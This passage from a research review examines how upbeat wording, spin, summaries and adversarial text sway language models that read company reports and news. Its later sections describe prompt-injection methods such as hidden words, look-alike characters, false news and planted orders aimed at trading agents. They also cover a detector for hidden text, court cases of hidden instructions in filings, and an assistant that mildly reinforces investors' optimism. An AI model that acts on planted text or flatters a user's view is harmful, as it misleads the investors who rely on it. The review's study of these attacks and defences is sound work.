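expected payoff of the stock = 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5

The stock's average payoff is more than the bond's $3 only if p is above 80%. To maximize its average payoff, a model should take the bond after one $10 payoff and the stock after two.

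Before each choice, the model saw a picture of something such as a marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and described the memories it brought to mind. The instructions said the picture had nothing to do with the investment. Zheng ranked the pictures by how positive people found them and divided them into ten equal groups. Moving up one group raised the share of risky choices by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get 16.8 points, but there are only nine steps from the lowest group to the highest, which gives about 15. The probabilities the model stated barely changed and stayed close to the correct ones.

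The pictures had less effect on the GPT-5 models, and more effect when a model had reported low confidence in its estimate. Pictures of financial markets had the strongest effect, but pictures of sport and weather had one too. A model was also more likely to choose the stock when it described the same picture more positively.

A probability estimate doesn't determine how much risk to take, so the title's claim that the models knew the right answer calls for some caution. A cheerful picture might have made the models more willing to gamble without changing their view of the odds. Even without pictures, the models chose the stock more often than their own estimates justified, so the pictures don't fully explain the gap between choices and estimates.

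Timing may also explain part of the result. The model made its choice soon after seeing the picture, but it answered the probability question later, after seeing a new payoff. When Zheng moved the probability question to directly after the picture, the pictures also had a small but statistically significant effect on its probability estimates.

In a further experiment, Zheng replaced the pictures with financial news and restaurant reviews. The models were versions of GPT-4o-mini given extra training on either positive or negative text. Positive passages again made the models more likely to choose the stock. The extra training also had a lasting effect. Models trained on positive financial news chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for those trained on negative news. For restaurant reviews, which are unrelated to investing, the figures were 51% and 42%.

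These results expose a gap in most tests of company wording, which measure only a label, a score or a forecast, as the paraphrase attacks on FinBERT and the experiment with upbeat misses did. Suppose a model reads a plain and an upbeat version of the same report and puts the chance of beating the market at 60% both times, but recommends the share only after the upbeat version. A test of its estimates would find no effect. Testing only the recommendation can also miss an effect. If upbeat wording raised the estimate in Zheng's game from 50% to 70%, a model that followed the 80% rule would still choose the bond, so the test would miss the 20-point distortion.

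An investor who wants to know whether framing affects a model's advice therefore has to ask for both an estimate and a recommendation, and compare them across versions of the same text. The order of the questions should match how the investor normally uses the model, since Zheng's estimates looked less robust when the question came right after the picture. If the investor took only the probability from the model and applied a fixed buying rule, a distorted recommendation couldn't affect the final decision, but a distorted probability still could.

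## Are models easier to sway than human analysts, and do they pass the slant on?

Upbeat wording also sways people, so a model that responds to it may still be no worse than the analyst it replaces. A fair comparison would give both the same report in plain and slanted versions. One study did this with medical research. For company text, the evidence on analysts comes from a simulation in which no analyst read the altered version.

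### What optimism does to analysts' forecasts

In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, Giuseppe Matera estimated how analysts would have responded if managers had worded their remarks differently. The data cover 35,203 annual earnings calls by 5,370 US companies and the forecasts analysts issued in the 15 days after each call.

Matera trained two predictive models on managers' remarks and several hundred financial measures. One predicts how much analysts expect earnings to change, and the other predicts how much earnings actually change. Both receive the remarks as FinBERT embeddings, with a placeholder in place of every number. Meta's Llama 3 then rewrote the remarks to make them more optimistic, for example, or more focused on risk, with instructions to keep the figures. Each predictive model scored both versions:

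effect of a rewrite = prediction from rewritten remarks − prediction from original remarks

over-reaction = effect on predicted forecasts − effect on predicted earnings

Rewriting a transcript can't change what a company earns, so the effect on predicted earnings reflects how companies usually perform after their managers talk that way. If analysts raise their forecasts by more than this effect, they are over-reacting.

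Optimistic rewrites raised predicted forecasts by 34.88 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the share price and predicted earnings by 25.76. For a $100 share, forecasts would rise by about 35 cents when a rise of 26 cents would be justified. Rewrites that stressed uncertainty lowered predicted forecasts by 9.22 basis points and predicted earnings by 41.09, so analysts seem to account for less than a quarter of the predicted drop in earnings. If these estimates are right, a company can influence analysts more by adding optimism than by cutting its warnings.

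The over-reaction of 9 cents probably understates the effect of strategic wording. The 26 cents comes from real calls, in which optimistic managers often had good reasons for their optimism. If a company adds cheerful language without good reason, analysts shouldn't raise their forecasts at all, and the whole 35 cents is an error.

However, these are a program's predictions about analysts, and the program depends on FinBERT, whose embeddings can shift a good deal even when the meaning stays the same. The rewrites may also have moved the predictions just because Llama 3 doesn't write the way managers talk. A neutral rewrite would have helped test for this, but all six of Matera's kinds of rewrite changed the emphasis or style.

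Some of the rewrites also changed the facts. In one example, a quarter that was "in line with our expectations" became "excellent, surpassing expectations", which would be a good reason to raise a forecast. A second copy of Llama 3 checked the rewrites, but it was told to check only that the numbers and structure were the same and the tone had clearly changed. The reported figures may also contain errors, since the effect on earnings is 25.76 basis points for both optimistic and confident language, and another pair of categories has matching numbers. The direction of the results is therefore more believable than their exact size.

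Even if the effects are real, analysts rely much more on the figures than on the prose. The financial measures alone explained 68.5% of the variation in how much analysts expected earnings to change over the next year, and adding the text raised this to 69.4%.

### Models and medical experts reading the same text

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models with people directly. They studied "spin", which in medicine means reporting a trial in a way that overstates the treatment's benefits. They mainly used 30 abstracts containing spin, all from cancer trials that had found no statistically significant benefit on their main measure.

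The abstracts came from a 2014 experiment by Boutron and colleagues, who rewrote each one without the spin. The two versions differed in length by no more than 25 words, and labels such as "treatment A" replaced the treatment names. One original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the alternative, which the rewrite changed to "not more effective".

In 2014, clinicians and cancer researchers rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Yun and colleagues later put the same question to 22 models. Spin raised the models' ratings by an average of 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for the experts, and it affected every model more than it did the experts. The experts also rated the spun trials as less rigorous, which suggests some of them noticed the spin and marked the studies down for it.

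When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But even the models that were right more than 80% of the time responded to spin more strongly than the experts did. Similarly, Phi-3.5-mini could usually identify an earnings beat in Khaybullina's experiment but hardly used it in its forecasts. Spin had much less effect when the prompt told the models to check for it before giving a rating.

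The models' response was nearly five times as large as the experts', but this ratio may exaggerate the difference in judgement. If people tend to choose ratings near the middle of the scale and models use all of it, the same change in judgement will produce a larger change in the models' ratings.

The two versions of an abstract didn't always contain the same facts, either. One pair described a trial of whether an extra procedure helped doctors find precancerous changes. The spun version reported a favourable result for women with mildly abnormal test results, 14.4% against 11.4%. The neutral version gave the result for all the women, 21.8% against 19.9%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 after the first version and 3 after the second. Part of that gap is a reasonable response to different figures. Since the experts read the same pairs,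 this problem affects the estimate of how strongly the models respond more than it affects the comparison with people.

Yun and colleagues later added 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and used GPT-4o to remove the spin from them. The average effect on the models was smaller, at 1.99 points, and no people took part.

Companies do something similar when they miss their main target and lead with the one division that grew. Like an abstract, an earnings release is a short account of results written by people who want them to look good. The models' general susceptibility to selective emphasis may therefore extend to company reports.

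The size of the gap between models and experts is less likely to carry over to finance. Medical researchers learn to treat a trial's main measure as decisive, and nothing in a company report has quite the same status. The consensus forecast comes closest, but analysts also have good reason to look at margins, orders and guidance. Financial analysts may be more or less resistant to spin than cancer specialists, though the simulation of earnings calls suggests that spin can sway them too. The models in the main test date from 2024 or earlier and were given only the abstract, whereas a 2026 model reading a filing can check the summary at the front against the accounts.

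### Six models and 198 students

A more recent study, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), tested gain and loss wording by giving models and students four choices between a safe option and a gamble. In one, a $600,000 reserve fund is at risk. The safe option preserves $200,000 in the gain wording and loses $400,000 in the loss wording. The gamble has a 10% to 50% chance of preserving the whole fund and otherwise preserves nothing.

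When the models had only this description, they chose the safe option much less often with the loss wording than with the gain wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. The students could open up to four cards with more information about the options before choosing. Their gap was 19 points when they opened no more than one card and 11 points across all their decisions. Overall, they chose the safe option 67% of the time with the gain wording and 56% with the loss wording.

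These numbers make the models look easier to sway, but Chandramouli and Gernand decline to compare the two effect sizes directly. The students always answered the two gain questions, about a disease outbreak and the reserve fund, before the two loss questions, about a storm and a wildfire, so the change of topic or fatigue could explain some of the gap between their gain and loss answers. The models received every topic in both wordings. They also answered without reasoning first, and Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were largely unaffected by gain and loss wording. Students may also respond differently from professional analysts.

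The cards are relevant to company reports because an analyst, human or machine, usually has more information than one sentence. All six models had a smaller gap with two cards than with none. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 11 with two and 4 with four. But GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from 60 points with no cards to 66 with four.

Extra information doesn't necessarily make a model less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so they may have pushed the models towards the safe option however the choice was worded. In a company report, the surrounding detail could instead reinforce the headline's framing, because the company wrote most of that detail too.

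### What a summary keeps and what it drops

Many investors read a model's summary instead of the filing, and that summary could pass on the company's slant. Yun and colleagues tested this with the medical abstracts. Their 22 models summarised both versions of each abstract in plain language, and three models, but no people, then rated the benefit from the summaries alone. Summaries of the spun abstracts scored 2.47 to 4.32 points higher, depending on which model did the rating. This is about as large as the effect of the abstracts themselves, so the summaries passed the spin on, but there is no clear sign that they amplified it.

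For company text, the best-known early study is *Bloated Disclosures* by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023). They used GPT-3.5 to summarise 1,790 MD&As and 8,537 earnings calls from 2009 to 2020. The MD&A summaries were about a fifth as long as the originals. To measure tone, they counted words from Loughran and McDonald's positive and negative lists:

tone = (positive words − negative words) ÷ (positive words + negative words)

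Summarizing made relatively positive documents more positive and relatively negative ones more negative. The average score rose from 0.398 to 0.424 in the more positive half of the earnings calls and fell from 0.092 to 0.082 in the other half. The MD&As changed more, with the standard deviation of their scores rising from 0.202 to 0.316.

Leaving out neutral words doesn't affect this score, so the summaries must have changed the balance of positive and negative words. Suppose a call has 70 positive words and 30 negative ones, for a score of 0.40. If the summary has 25 positive words and 10 negative ones, its score is 15/35, or 0.43. A short text has fewer words to count, so chance could spread the scores out, but it wouldn't consistently make positive documents more positive and negative ones more negative.

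This amplification helps a company only if its report already sounds better than most. If the bad news is still apparent, the summary will sound worse than the report. Kim and colleagues also found that the summaries' tone explained two-day share-price reactions better than the originals' tone did, especially for MD&As. They take this as evidence that GPT-3.5 removed padding and kept what mattered.

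One example is Disney's earnings call of November 2022, in which the chief executive followed poor results with a long account of Halloween events at the theme parks. GPT-3.5's summary cut nearly two paragraphs about the celebrations to one sentence and still reported the streaming business's operating losses, but it also kept the call's upbeat tone. Companies may therefore gain less from burying bad news in irrelevant detail when investors read summaries, but they could still benefit from a confident tone.

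A closer match with share prices doesn't prove that a summary is free of slant. If investors respond to upbeat language themselves, a summary that preserves it could match their reaction better than one that removes it. The January 2024 draft carries a notice that Kim and colleagues are re-evaluating their data, methods and conclusions. Because of that notice, and because GPT-3.5 is several generations old, the study is mainly of historical interest.

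### How newer summaries change the verdict

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a summary leads to the same investment verdict as the full document. They used 300 management discussion and analysis (MD&A) sections from quarterly reports and 297 earnings calls, from large US companies in 2025. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, condensed each one to a short list of points, about 4% of the original length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then classified the share as bearish, neutral or bullish, once from the full text and once from the summary.

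| Document | Verdict changed on rereading the original | Verdict changed with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| MD&A | 7.0% | 31.5% |
| Earnings call | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Random variation between readings therefore explains less than a quarter of the changes. To look for other causes, Lee and colleagues split the documents into individual facts and classed each as a headline fact, such as a rise in revenue, or as context, such as a caveat, an offsetting cost or a comparison with expectations. Context made up 25% of the facts in the MD&As but only 9% of those in the summaries. Earnings calls are shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

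Lee and colleagues then put the missing context back into the summaries that had changed a verdict. This restored the original verdict for 37% of the MD&As. Adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts restored it for only 16% to 19%, so the missing context seems to have been part of the cause.

A company could exploit this by stating good news as a simple headline and putting the qualifications elsewhere. It might report 12% revenue growth in a filing, then disclose several pages later that most of the growth came from an acquisition. The company would have hidden nothing, but a summary that kept only the first statement, while accurate, would make it look stronger than the filing does.

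But context can also help the company. A summary that leaves out the explanation that a one-off charge caused a loss, for example, makes the company look worse. In the study, some summarising models tended to make the verdicts more bullish and others more bearish, so a company that doesn't know which model its investors use can't count on summaries to improve its image.

A changed verdict isn't always a mistake either. Lee and colleagues treat the verdict on the full text as the standard, but upbeat language in that text could have swayed that verdict. Their results show that summaries often change another model's verdict on a company, but not how much of the company's slant they pass on. To measure that, they would have needed to compare slanted and plain versions of the same document, like the paired medical abstracts.

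Studies of other kinds of text suggest that models can soften tone or strengthen it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that most of the models tested changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of their summaries. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, whereas GPT-3.5 strengthened the positive tone of upbeat company documents.

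Models also seem to make text more emotional when they edit it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models revising essays about self-driving cars increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. When people edited, the amount of language expressing any given emotion typically changed by less than 5%. An investor who asks a model to polish a research note may therefore get back a more emotional text, even if the company's own wording did not influence the model.

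### Does an assistant push back?

Investors also ask models to respond to their opinions. *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2025) compared model and human replies to posts on r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum where private investors discuss shares. The study selected 15,206 posts from 2013 to 2022 that made a detailed case about a single company and had at least one human reply. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023, wrote replies to the same posts.

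To measure how a reply changed the conversation, they had a model estimate the probability that the share would rise in the short run, with and without the reply:

effect of a reply = P(rise, given post and reply) − P(rise, given post alone)

The average probability was 0.63 for the posts alone. Mistral's replies raised it by 0.03, and the human replies lowered it by 0.23, to 0.40. People on the forum therefore challenged the typical post, which was optimistic, while Mistral mildly reinforced it.

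This could simply mean that Mistral agreed with whatever the investor wrote. If so, its replies to pessimistic posts should have been more pessimistic than the human ones. They were still more optimistic, by 0.10 to 0.13 depending on the scoring model. Balasubramaniam and colleagues conclude that the model leans towards optimism, and they explain the pattern with a model of replies that has roughly this form:

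view in the reply = w × view in the post + (1 − w) × default view

Here w is the weight the model gives to the investor's opinion. Suppose w is 0.5 and the model's default view is that the share has a 0.7 chance of rising. The model then replies to a pessimistic post at 0.2 with 0.45, which differs considerably from the investor's view, but replies to an optimistic post at 0.8 with 0.75, which hardly differs. In the full version, the model also tends to state its view more decisively, which moves the stated view further from the midpoint.

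Some of the optimism seems to come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Balasubramaniam and colleagues repeated the test with the base version of Mistral, which continues a text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. When this base version also did the scoring, its replies were only about 0.02 more optimistic than the human ones, compared with 0.11 for the assistant version. Companies train assistants to give replies that people find helpful and agreeable, which may discourage blunt criticism of a share. Telling the assistant to answer as a professional investor reduced the gap only slightly.

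The main result may exaggerate the gap between the assistant and people, because Mistral-7B-Instruct scored its own replies. The gap was less than half as large when the base version did the scoring. The forum's users may also be harsher than most people an investor would consult, and they aren't professional analysts. Results from a small 2023 model are weak evidence of how 2026 assistants respond to an investment thesis.

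Investors wrote the posts, so the study doesn't measure how a company's wording affects the reply. But an investor convinced by a company's upbeat account may well repeat it when asking an assistant for a second opinion. If the assistant responds as Mistral did, it will push back less than forum users would, even if it has never seen the company's report.

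## Can text mislead the machine while looking normal to people?

In the tests so far, people could see the same words that the models processed. A company could also try to make the two versions differ, using hidden text or look-alike characters. Look-alike characters are letters from another alphabet that are nearly identical to ordinary ones, so a word can look normal to a person but be spelled differently for software. A sceptical reader can't adjust for either trick, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

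Some visible tricks come close to this. Bradford Levy, who teaches at the University of Chicago, has students reorder the sections of an annual report to get better responses from language models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). Reordering can work because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. A person could still read every word of the report but might not guess why a section had moved.

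### One day of altered headlines

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, tested both hidden text and look-alike characters on a simulated trading system for ten large US shares. For each share, the system calculates

signal = w₁ × forecast price change + w₂ × average news sentiment over seven days

It buys a share when the signal is high enough and bets against the share when the signal is low enough. Over 14 months from February 2024, it returned 19.2% with FinBERT scoring the headlines and 7.9% using price forecasts alone.

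Rizvani and colleagues then altered the headlines about one share on one day and reran the whole simulation. They repeated this for every share on each day it had news. When look-alike characters replaced letters in the company's name, the FinBERT system failed to match 99% of 6,012 altered headlines to the right share, so it ignored them.

A few hidden words about losses and layoffs reversed FinBERT's classification of about two-thirds of headlines. The paper gives the rate as 67% in its introduction and 65.6% in its results. Both figures understate the effect, because more bad news can't reverse a headline that is already negative. Of nine NVIDIA headlines from 1 August 2024, seven changed from positive to negative and the other two became more negative. The day's average score fell from 0.50 to −0.89, which lowers the seven-day average by 1.39/7, or about 0.20, while that day is included.

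Altering headlines on a single day reduced the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points with look-alike characters and 3.2 points with hidden text. The largest reduction was 17.7 points with either method, from altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024. But using look-alike characters in NVIDIA's headlines a day later would have raised the return by 4.6 points.

The average losses look too large to be typical. All the news about all ten shares added only 11.3 points over the 14 months, so losing one day's news about one share shouldn't cost a third of that. The simulated portfolio was probably very sensitive to small changes, and its original run may have been lucky. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found much smaller losses with a different system. Instructions planted in social-media posts cost an average of $30 per attempt on a $100,000 portfolio,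 or 0.03%, when they affected a single day's decision.

### Results for larger models

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the test with larger models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Right company, normal headline | Right company, look-alike characters | Verdict reversed by hidden text | Average change in score with hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% | −0.90 |
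| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% | −0.10 |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86.4% | −1.01 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45.0% | −0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% | −0.52 |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% | −1.03 |

OpenAI's o3 was the least affected. One altered day moved its final return by an average of 0.5 points with look-alike characters and 0.7 with hidden text, compared with 2.0 and 2.1 for GPT-5. Rizvani and colleagues credit o3's reasoning, which they say let it recognise the foreign letters and correct for them. But o3 Pro, a version that reasons for longer, did far worse, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

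The hidden-text results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are also hard to interpret. The hidden words were always negative, so they should have lowered the scores. GPT-4o's verdict reversed 45% of the time, yet its average score hardly moved, so many of the changes must have been upward. Some of its reversals may therefore reflect general instability rather than a response to the hidden words.

All of these models are now old, but newer assistants still read hidden text. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant Codex an algebra quiz file containing an extra problem that was invisible on the page. Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. The problem was harmless, so they might have been more careful if the hidden text had tried to change an investment recommendation.

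### Why false news works better than orders

An attacker doesn't need to hide anything if the agent will act on a false story. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) compared made-up news with commands telling a trading agent, for example, to ignore its instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and decided whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US stocks. The whole study covers about 10,000 decisions. An attack counted as successful if it changed the action or the number of shares. Neither changed in 150 repeat runs without an attack.

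The false stories succeeded 62% of the time and the orders 14%. A quarter of the orders concerned tools the agent didn't have, and without those the rate was 16%. Wang and Saxena argue that the orders did worse because an order conflicts with the agent's instructions, while a false story fits them, since the agent's job is to trade on news. Two stories of about 30 words changed the decision on all 15 shares every time. In one, the chief executive had been arrested, and in the other, the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Vague claims that sentiment had turned succeeded only 51% of the time.

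Trading on news of an arrest can be reasonable, and the agent had no way to check the story. The test measures how much weight an agent gives to unverified news, not how well it can investigate.

More capable models did only somewhat better. Five of the attacks succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 44% on GPT-4o and 45% on GPT-5. In most of the tests, a label marked the false item as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the label was present, but it changed its decision 46% of the time when the same stories appeared as ordinary headlines. The 12 stories in that comparison were chosen because they had worked against GPT-4o-mini, so the rate for false news in general could well be lower.

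### Why a filter can't tell false news from real news

Suppose a filter examines only the text of each story. If a false report of an arrest has the same wording as a true one, the filter has to treat them the same way:

P(block | false report) = P(block | true report with the same wording)

A filter that blocks 80% of convincing false arrest reports will also block about 80% of similar true ones, which traders badly need. It can still catch clumsy fakes because their wording differs from that of real news.

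Wang and Saxena also varied how the arrest story was written. It went from always succeeding to never succeeding when they removed either the official source or the urgent phrasing, although the claim stayed the same. They ran each wording only five times, on one share, so the result may not hold as neatly elsewhere. These cues seem to matter, but a filter can't simply penalise them, because real breaking news has them too. To do better, the filter needs information from outside the story, such as whether an independent outlet has confirmed the arrest.

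Checking the source would do little to protect investors from a company's own slant, because the company's filings would pass the check however misleading their wording was.

### Do several agents catch what one misses?

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents, which could in principle catch each other's mistakes. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, tested this with simulated trading in Apple shares during November 2021. They added relentlessly negative posts until these made up 15% to 75% of the social-media posts the system read. The systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the losses compare each one with its own return without the added posts:

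| Design | Loss of return (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One agent reads everything | 5.2 to 6.2 |
| Three analysts report to one coordinator | 0.6 to 4.4 |
| Three analysts report to separate bullish and bearish coordinators | 0.1 to 1.3 |

The single agent also did worst when Sua and colleagues switched to Qwen2.5-7B, although the test covered only one stock over one month, a very small sample. The team of agents had an advantage because only one of its three analysts read the posts, while the other two used news and company fundamentals.

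Adding agents helps much less when they debate each other than when they report separately. In Wang and Saxena's test, false stories changed 75% of a single agent's decisions and 74% of those made after three analysts had debated. When three analysts reported separately to an agent that combined their views, the rate fell to 9%. The false story still appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, but the trading agent usually didn't act on it because the combined summary was cautious, whereas the debate had produced an apparent consensus.

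A majority vote has a different weakness, because one misled analyst can decide the outcome when the others are split. Na and colleagues gave false news to one of three analysts in a system based on GPT-4.1. News meant to cause a sale succeeded 0.7% of the time, while news meant to cause a purchase succeeded 44.2% of the time. The other analysts were often already bullish, and if one of them favoured buying, the misled analyst supplied the second vote. Corrupting two of the three raised the success rate for purchases to 68.7%. A company's annual report could have a similar effect on a real system, because several agents may rely on the same report.

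### Comparing the page with the file

Unlike false news, hidden text creates a mismatch between the file and the visible page, which software can find without knowing what is true. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that looks for passages resembling instructions to a language model. It then runs optical character recognition on an image of the place where each passage should appear. Words in the file that are missing from the image are probably hidden. This comparison works for many ways of hiding text because it does not depend on detecting a particular technique.

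The tool found at least part of the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents known to contain them. It raised three false alarms in 3,257 papers from a machine-learning conference, a rate of 0.092%. The average paper took 68 seconds on a laptop, so one laptop could check more than 1,200 a day.

However, the standard version checks only passages similar to phrases on a short list, such as "give a positive review". It could easily miss the hidden words about losses and layoffs that Rizvani and colleagues used, because those aren't instructions. To catch them, an investor would have to compare the whole document. That would take longer and probably raise more false alarms, since small print caused one of the three. A full comparison should also detect many look-alike characters, because the recognition software would usually read them as ordinary letters.

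### Could a company do this in a filing?

Rizvani and colleagues quote an earlier suggestion that a dishonest company could disguise bad news in its filings so that analysts' search tools would miss it. They tested headlines, and their 99% result wouldn't carry over to filings. It came from disguising the company's name, and EDGAR lists each filing under the company that submitted it. Disguising a word such as "impairment" might defeat a keyword search, but o3's results suggest that some language models would still recognise it.

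EDGAR's format rules limit some tricks. The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Manual (Volume II)* (2025) allows plain text, HTML, XML and, in some cases, PDF or XBRL, a format for tagged financial data. The SEC also prohibits executable code and can suspend submissions that contain it. The SEC's *17 C.F.R. Part 232—Regulation S-T* defines such code as instructions that need more than a browser's built-in ability to display a document. The ban is aimed at programs and wouldn't by itself rule out an invisible sentence.

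A company also can't put required information only in a picture, where people could read it but text-based software could not. It must be available as searchable text, according to *EDGAR*, a guide from Toppan Merrill, a firm that prepares filings.

The stronger deterrent is that hidden wording would leave evidence under the company's own name. Filings stay on the public record, so anyone could compare the visible page with the underlying file years later, and the company would find hidden wording hard to explain to a court hearing a claim over misleading statements. In return, the company would gain an uncertain influence on some investors' models. Favourable visible wording is much safer, because the company can defend it as an honest description.

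No hidden instruction appears to have been documented in a securities filing. The nearest parallels come from the courts. In a 2026 lawsuit in Connecticut, a man representing himself hid instructions in his court papers telling any AI system that read them to favour his side. The court described the text as "nearly invisible to a human reader", according to 404 Media's *Person hides prompt injection in legal filing*. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* notes that a person noticed it, not a security tool. The judge barred the man from filing electronically. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that this is believed to be the first US sanction of its kind. A Brazilian labour court had already sanctioned two lawyers for hidden text in May 2026, according to Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking*.

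Turrin's *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack* describes finding hidden instructions in an industry report on tokenised bank deposits, which are deposits recorded as digital tokens. This is the closest case in finance. Murray's collection of real examples includes CVs, research papers, theses and blogs but no securities filings. However, he searched mainly for papers and CVs, so his collection is weak evidence about whether filings on EDGAR contain hidden instructions.

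## Are companies writing for language models, and what holds them back?

Hidden text seems to be rare or absent in company filings, but upbeat wording is common and may be becoming more so. The warning that companies now write for machines combines three claims: that the tone of their reports has changed, that they changed it to sway machine readers, and that this worked. There is some evidence that the tone has changed, but much less about the motive. Most studies of the results measure share prices rather than language models' assessments.

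### More upbeat reports from 27 companies

Keren Bar-Hava, a professor at the Hebrew University's business school, examined 108 MD&As that 27 large US companies published from 2021 to 2024. The D&O Diary, a blog about the legal liability of directors and officers, summarises the findings from Bar-Hava's June 2025 opinion article in the *Wall Street Journal*. The tone grew steadily more positive, even when results got worse, and the most positive reports often came from the worst performers. "Growth", "resilient" and "opportunity" became more common, while "might" and "could" became less common.

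Bar-Hava calls this "strategy". In this view, companies know that software flags vague language, compares their tone with their competitors' and feeds news summaries, so they write to do well with it.

The rise in tone is believable, but four reports from each company, with no comparison group, can't establish why it happened. All 27 companies are large and probably have many machine readers, whereas Cao and colleagues could also look at companies with few. Managers of struggling companies also had reasons to sound confident long before software read their reports.

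Bar-Hava's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, proposes two scores from 0 to 5 for detecting such writing. The AI Orientation Score rises with measurable language, common keywords, structured formatting and an impersonal, consistent tone. The AI Manipulation Exposure Index (AI-MEX) rises with missing performance figures, vague aspirations, repeated positive words and upbeat language despite poor results. ChatGPT and Gemini scored a separate sample of 80 MD&As from 20 companies. Orientation scores rose from 2021 to 2024, AI-MEX was higher at companies with weak finances, and by 2024 over 60% of companies scored high on both.

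The link between AI-MEX and weak finances is partly circular, because "upbeat language despite poor results" raises a company's score. If two companies publish the same cheerful text and only one lost money, that one will score higher. Clear headings and exact figures also help human readers, which is a problem for the orientation score.

ChatGPT and Gemini mostly agreed on the scores, which suggests that the scoring is repeatable. But both models followed the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores measure an intention to sway machines. The sample is also small, at 20 companies. Thirteen would be enough for "over 60%", and if the 20 were a random sample, the true share could then be between about 41% and 85%.

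### Written by a model or written for one

Companies may also sound more upbeat because they use language models to write. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites a 2025 survey by the National Investor Relations Institute, which found that nearly 60% of investor-relations staff used AI in their work.

Irons (2025), in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, used two commercial detectors to look for AI-like text in earnings calls. After the release of GPT-4 in early 2023, such text became significantly more common in managers' prepared remarks but not in their answers to questions, as we would expect if managers were drafting scripts with a model. The AI-like text was more positive and less uncertain than the rest. Bar-Hava found the same combination in the MD&As. A company could therefore produce this pattern by asking ChatGPT to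 tidy its draft, without thinking about machine readers.

*More Than Human* examines earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 and also finds that AI-generated language is more positive. But managers with stronger incentives to distort investors' views used less of it, the opposite of what we would expect if AI drafting were mainly a way to produce spin.

This is evidence against only one version of the warning. A manager who wants to mislead investors may prefer to choose each word personally, and could still be writing for a machine. Detectors can also miss heavily edited text.

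The findings differ on how investors respond. In *More Than Human*, AI-generated language was associated with larger share-price responses to earnings releases, smaller errors in analysts' forecasts and a narrower gap between buying and selling prices. The benefits were greater when the chief executive normally spoke unclearly, and a statistical test suggested that the language caused the improvements. Irons found that tone was more strongly linked to returns when the text was not AI-like. Both findings could be true if AI drafting makes a company's results easier to understand but its positive tone less informative.

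Jujun Huang of Binghamton University and co-authors studied whether calls are starting to sound alike. They found strong similarities among companies' prepared presentations, while the live question sessions remained distinct, according to *Will AI make corporate communication sound the same?* (Ammann, 2026). Greater similarity was associated with a more negative initial market reaction. Huang suggests that investors take similar language for boilerplate and infer that it contains little news about the company.

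Esade's *When AI writes risk* covers more than five million sentences from the risk sections of US filings and reports that the number of AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT's launch. Sections with more AI drafting were easier to read but less specific, and their publication led to less trading and weaker price reactions. A weak reaction to a risk section could suit a company with bad news to report, but a more negative reaction to an earnings call is the opposite of what strategic wording is meant to achieve.

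### When a machine seems to be asking

A field experiment in China, described in *Corporate Communication with AI-Equipped Investors* (Lin, 2025), tested whether managers behave differently towards machines. Many Chinese companies hold online earnings conferences, where investors type questions and managers reply publicly in writing. At each of 2,734 conferences between 14 April and 6 June 2025, the researchers asked managers four questions, about the company's results, its prospects, its industry and the industry's future.

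Half the companies, chosen at random by a computer, got the questions in ordinary language. The rest got the same questions in robotic language, with tags such as "[inquiry-001]" and, where the platform allowed it, a chatbot-style profile picture.

Ni (2025), in *Talk to AI-Equipped Investors*, reports that managers were 13% less likely to answer the robotic questions, and that their tone was significantly less positive when they did. Because the question styles were randomly assigned, this is much better evidence of a response to machines than a trend in 27 companies' reports is. But the response is the opposite of what Bar-Hava describes.

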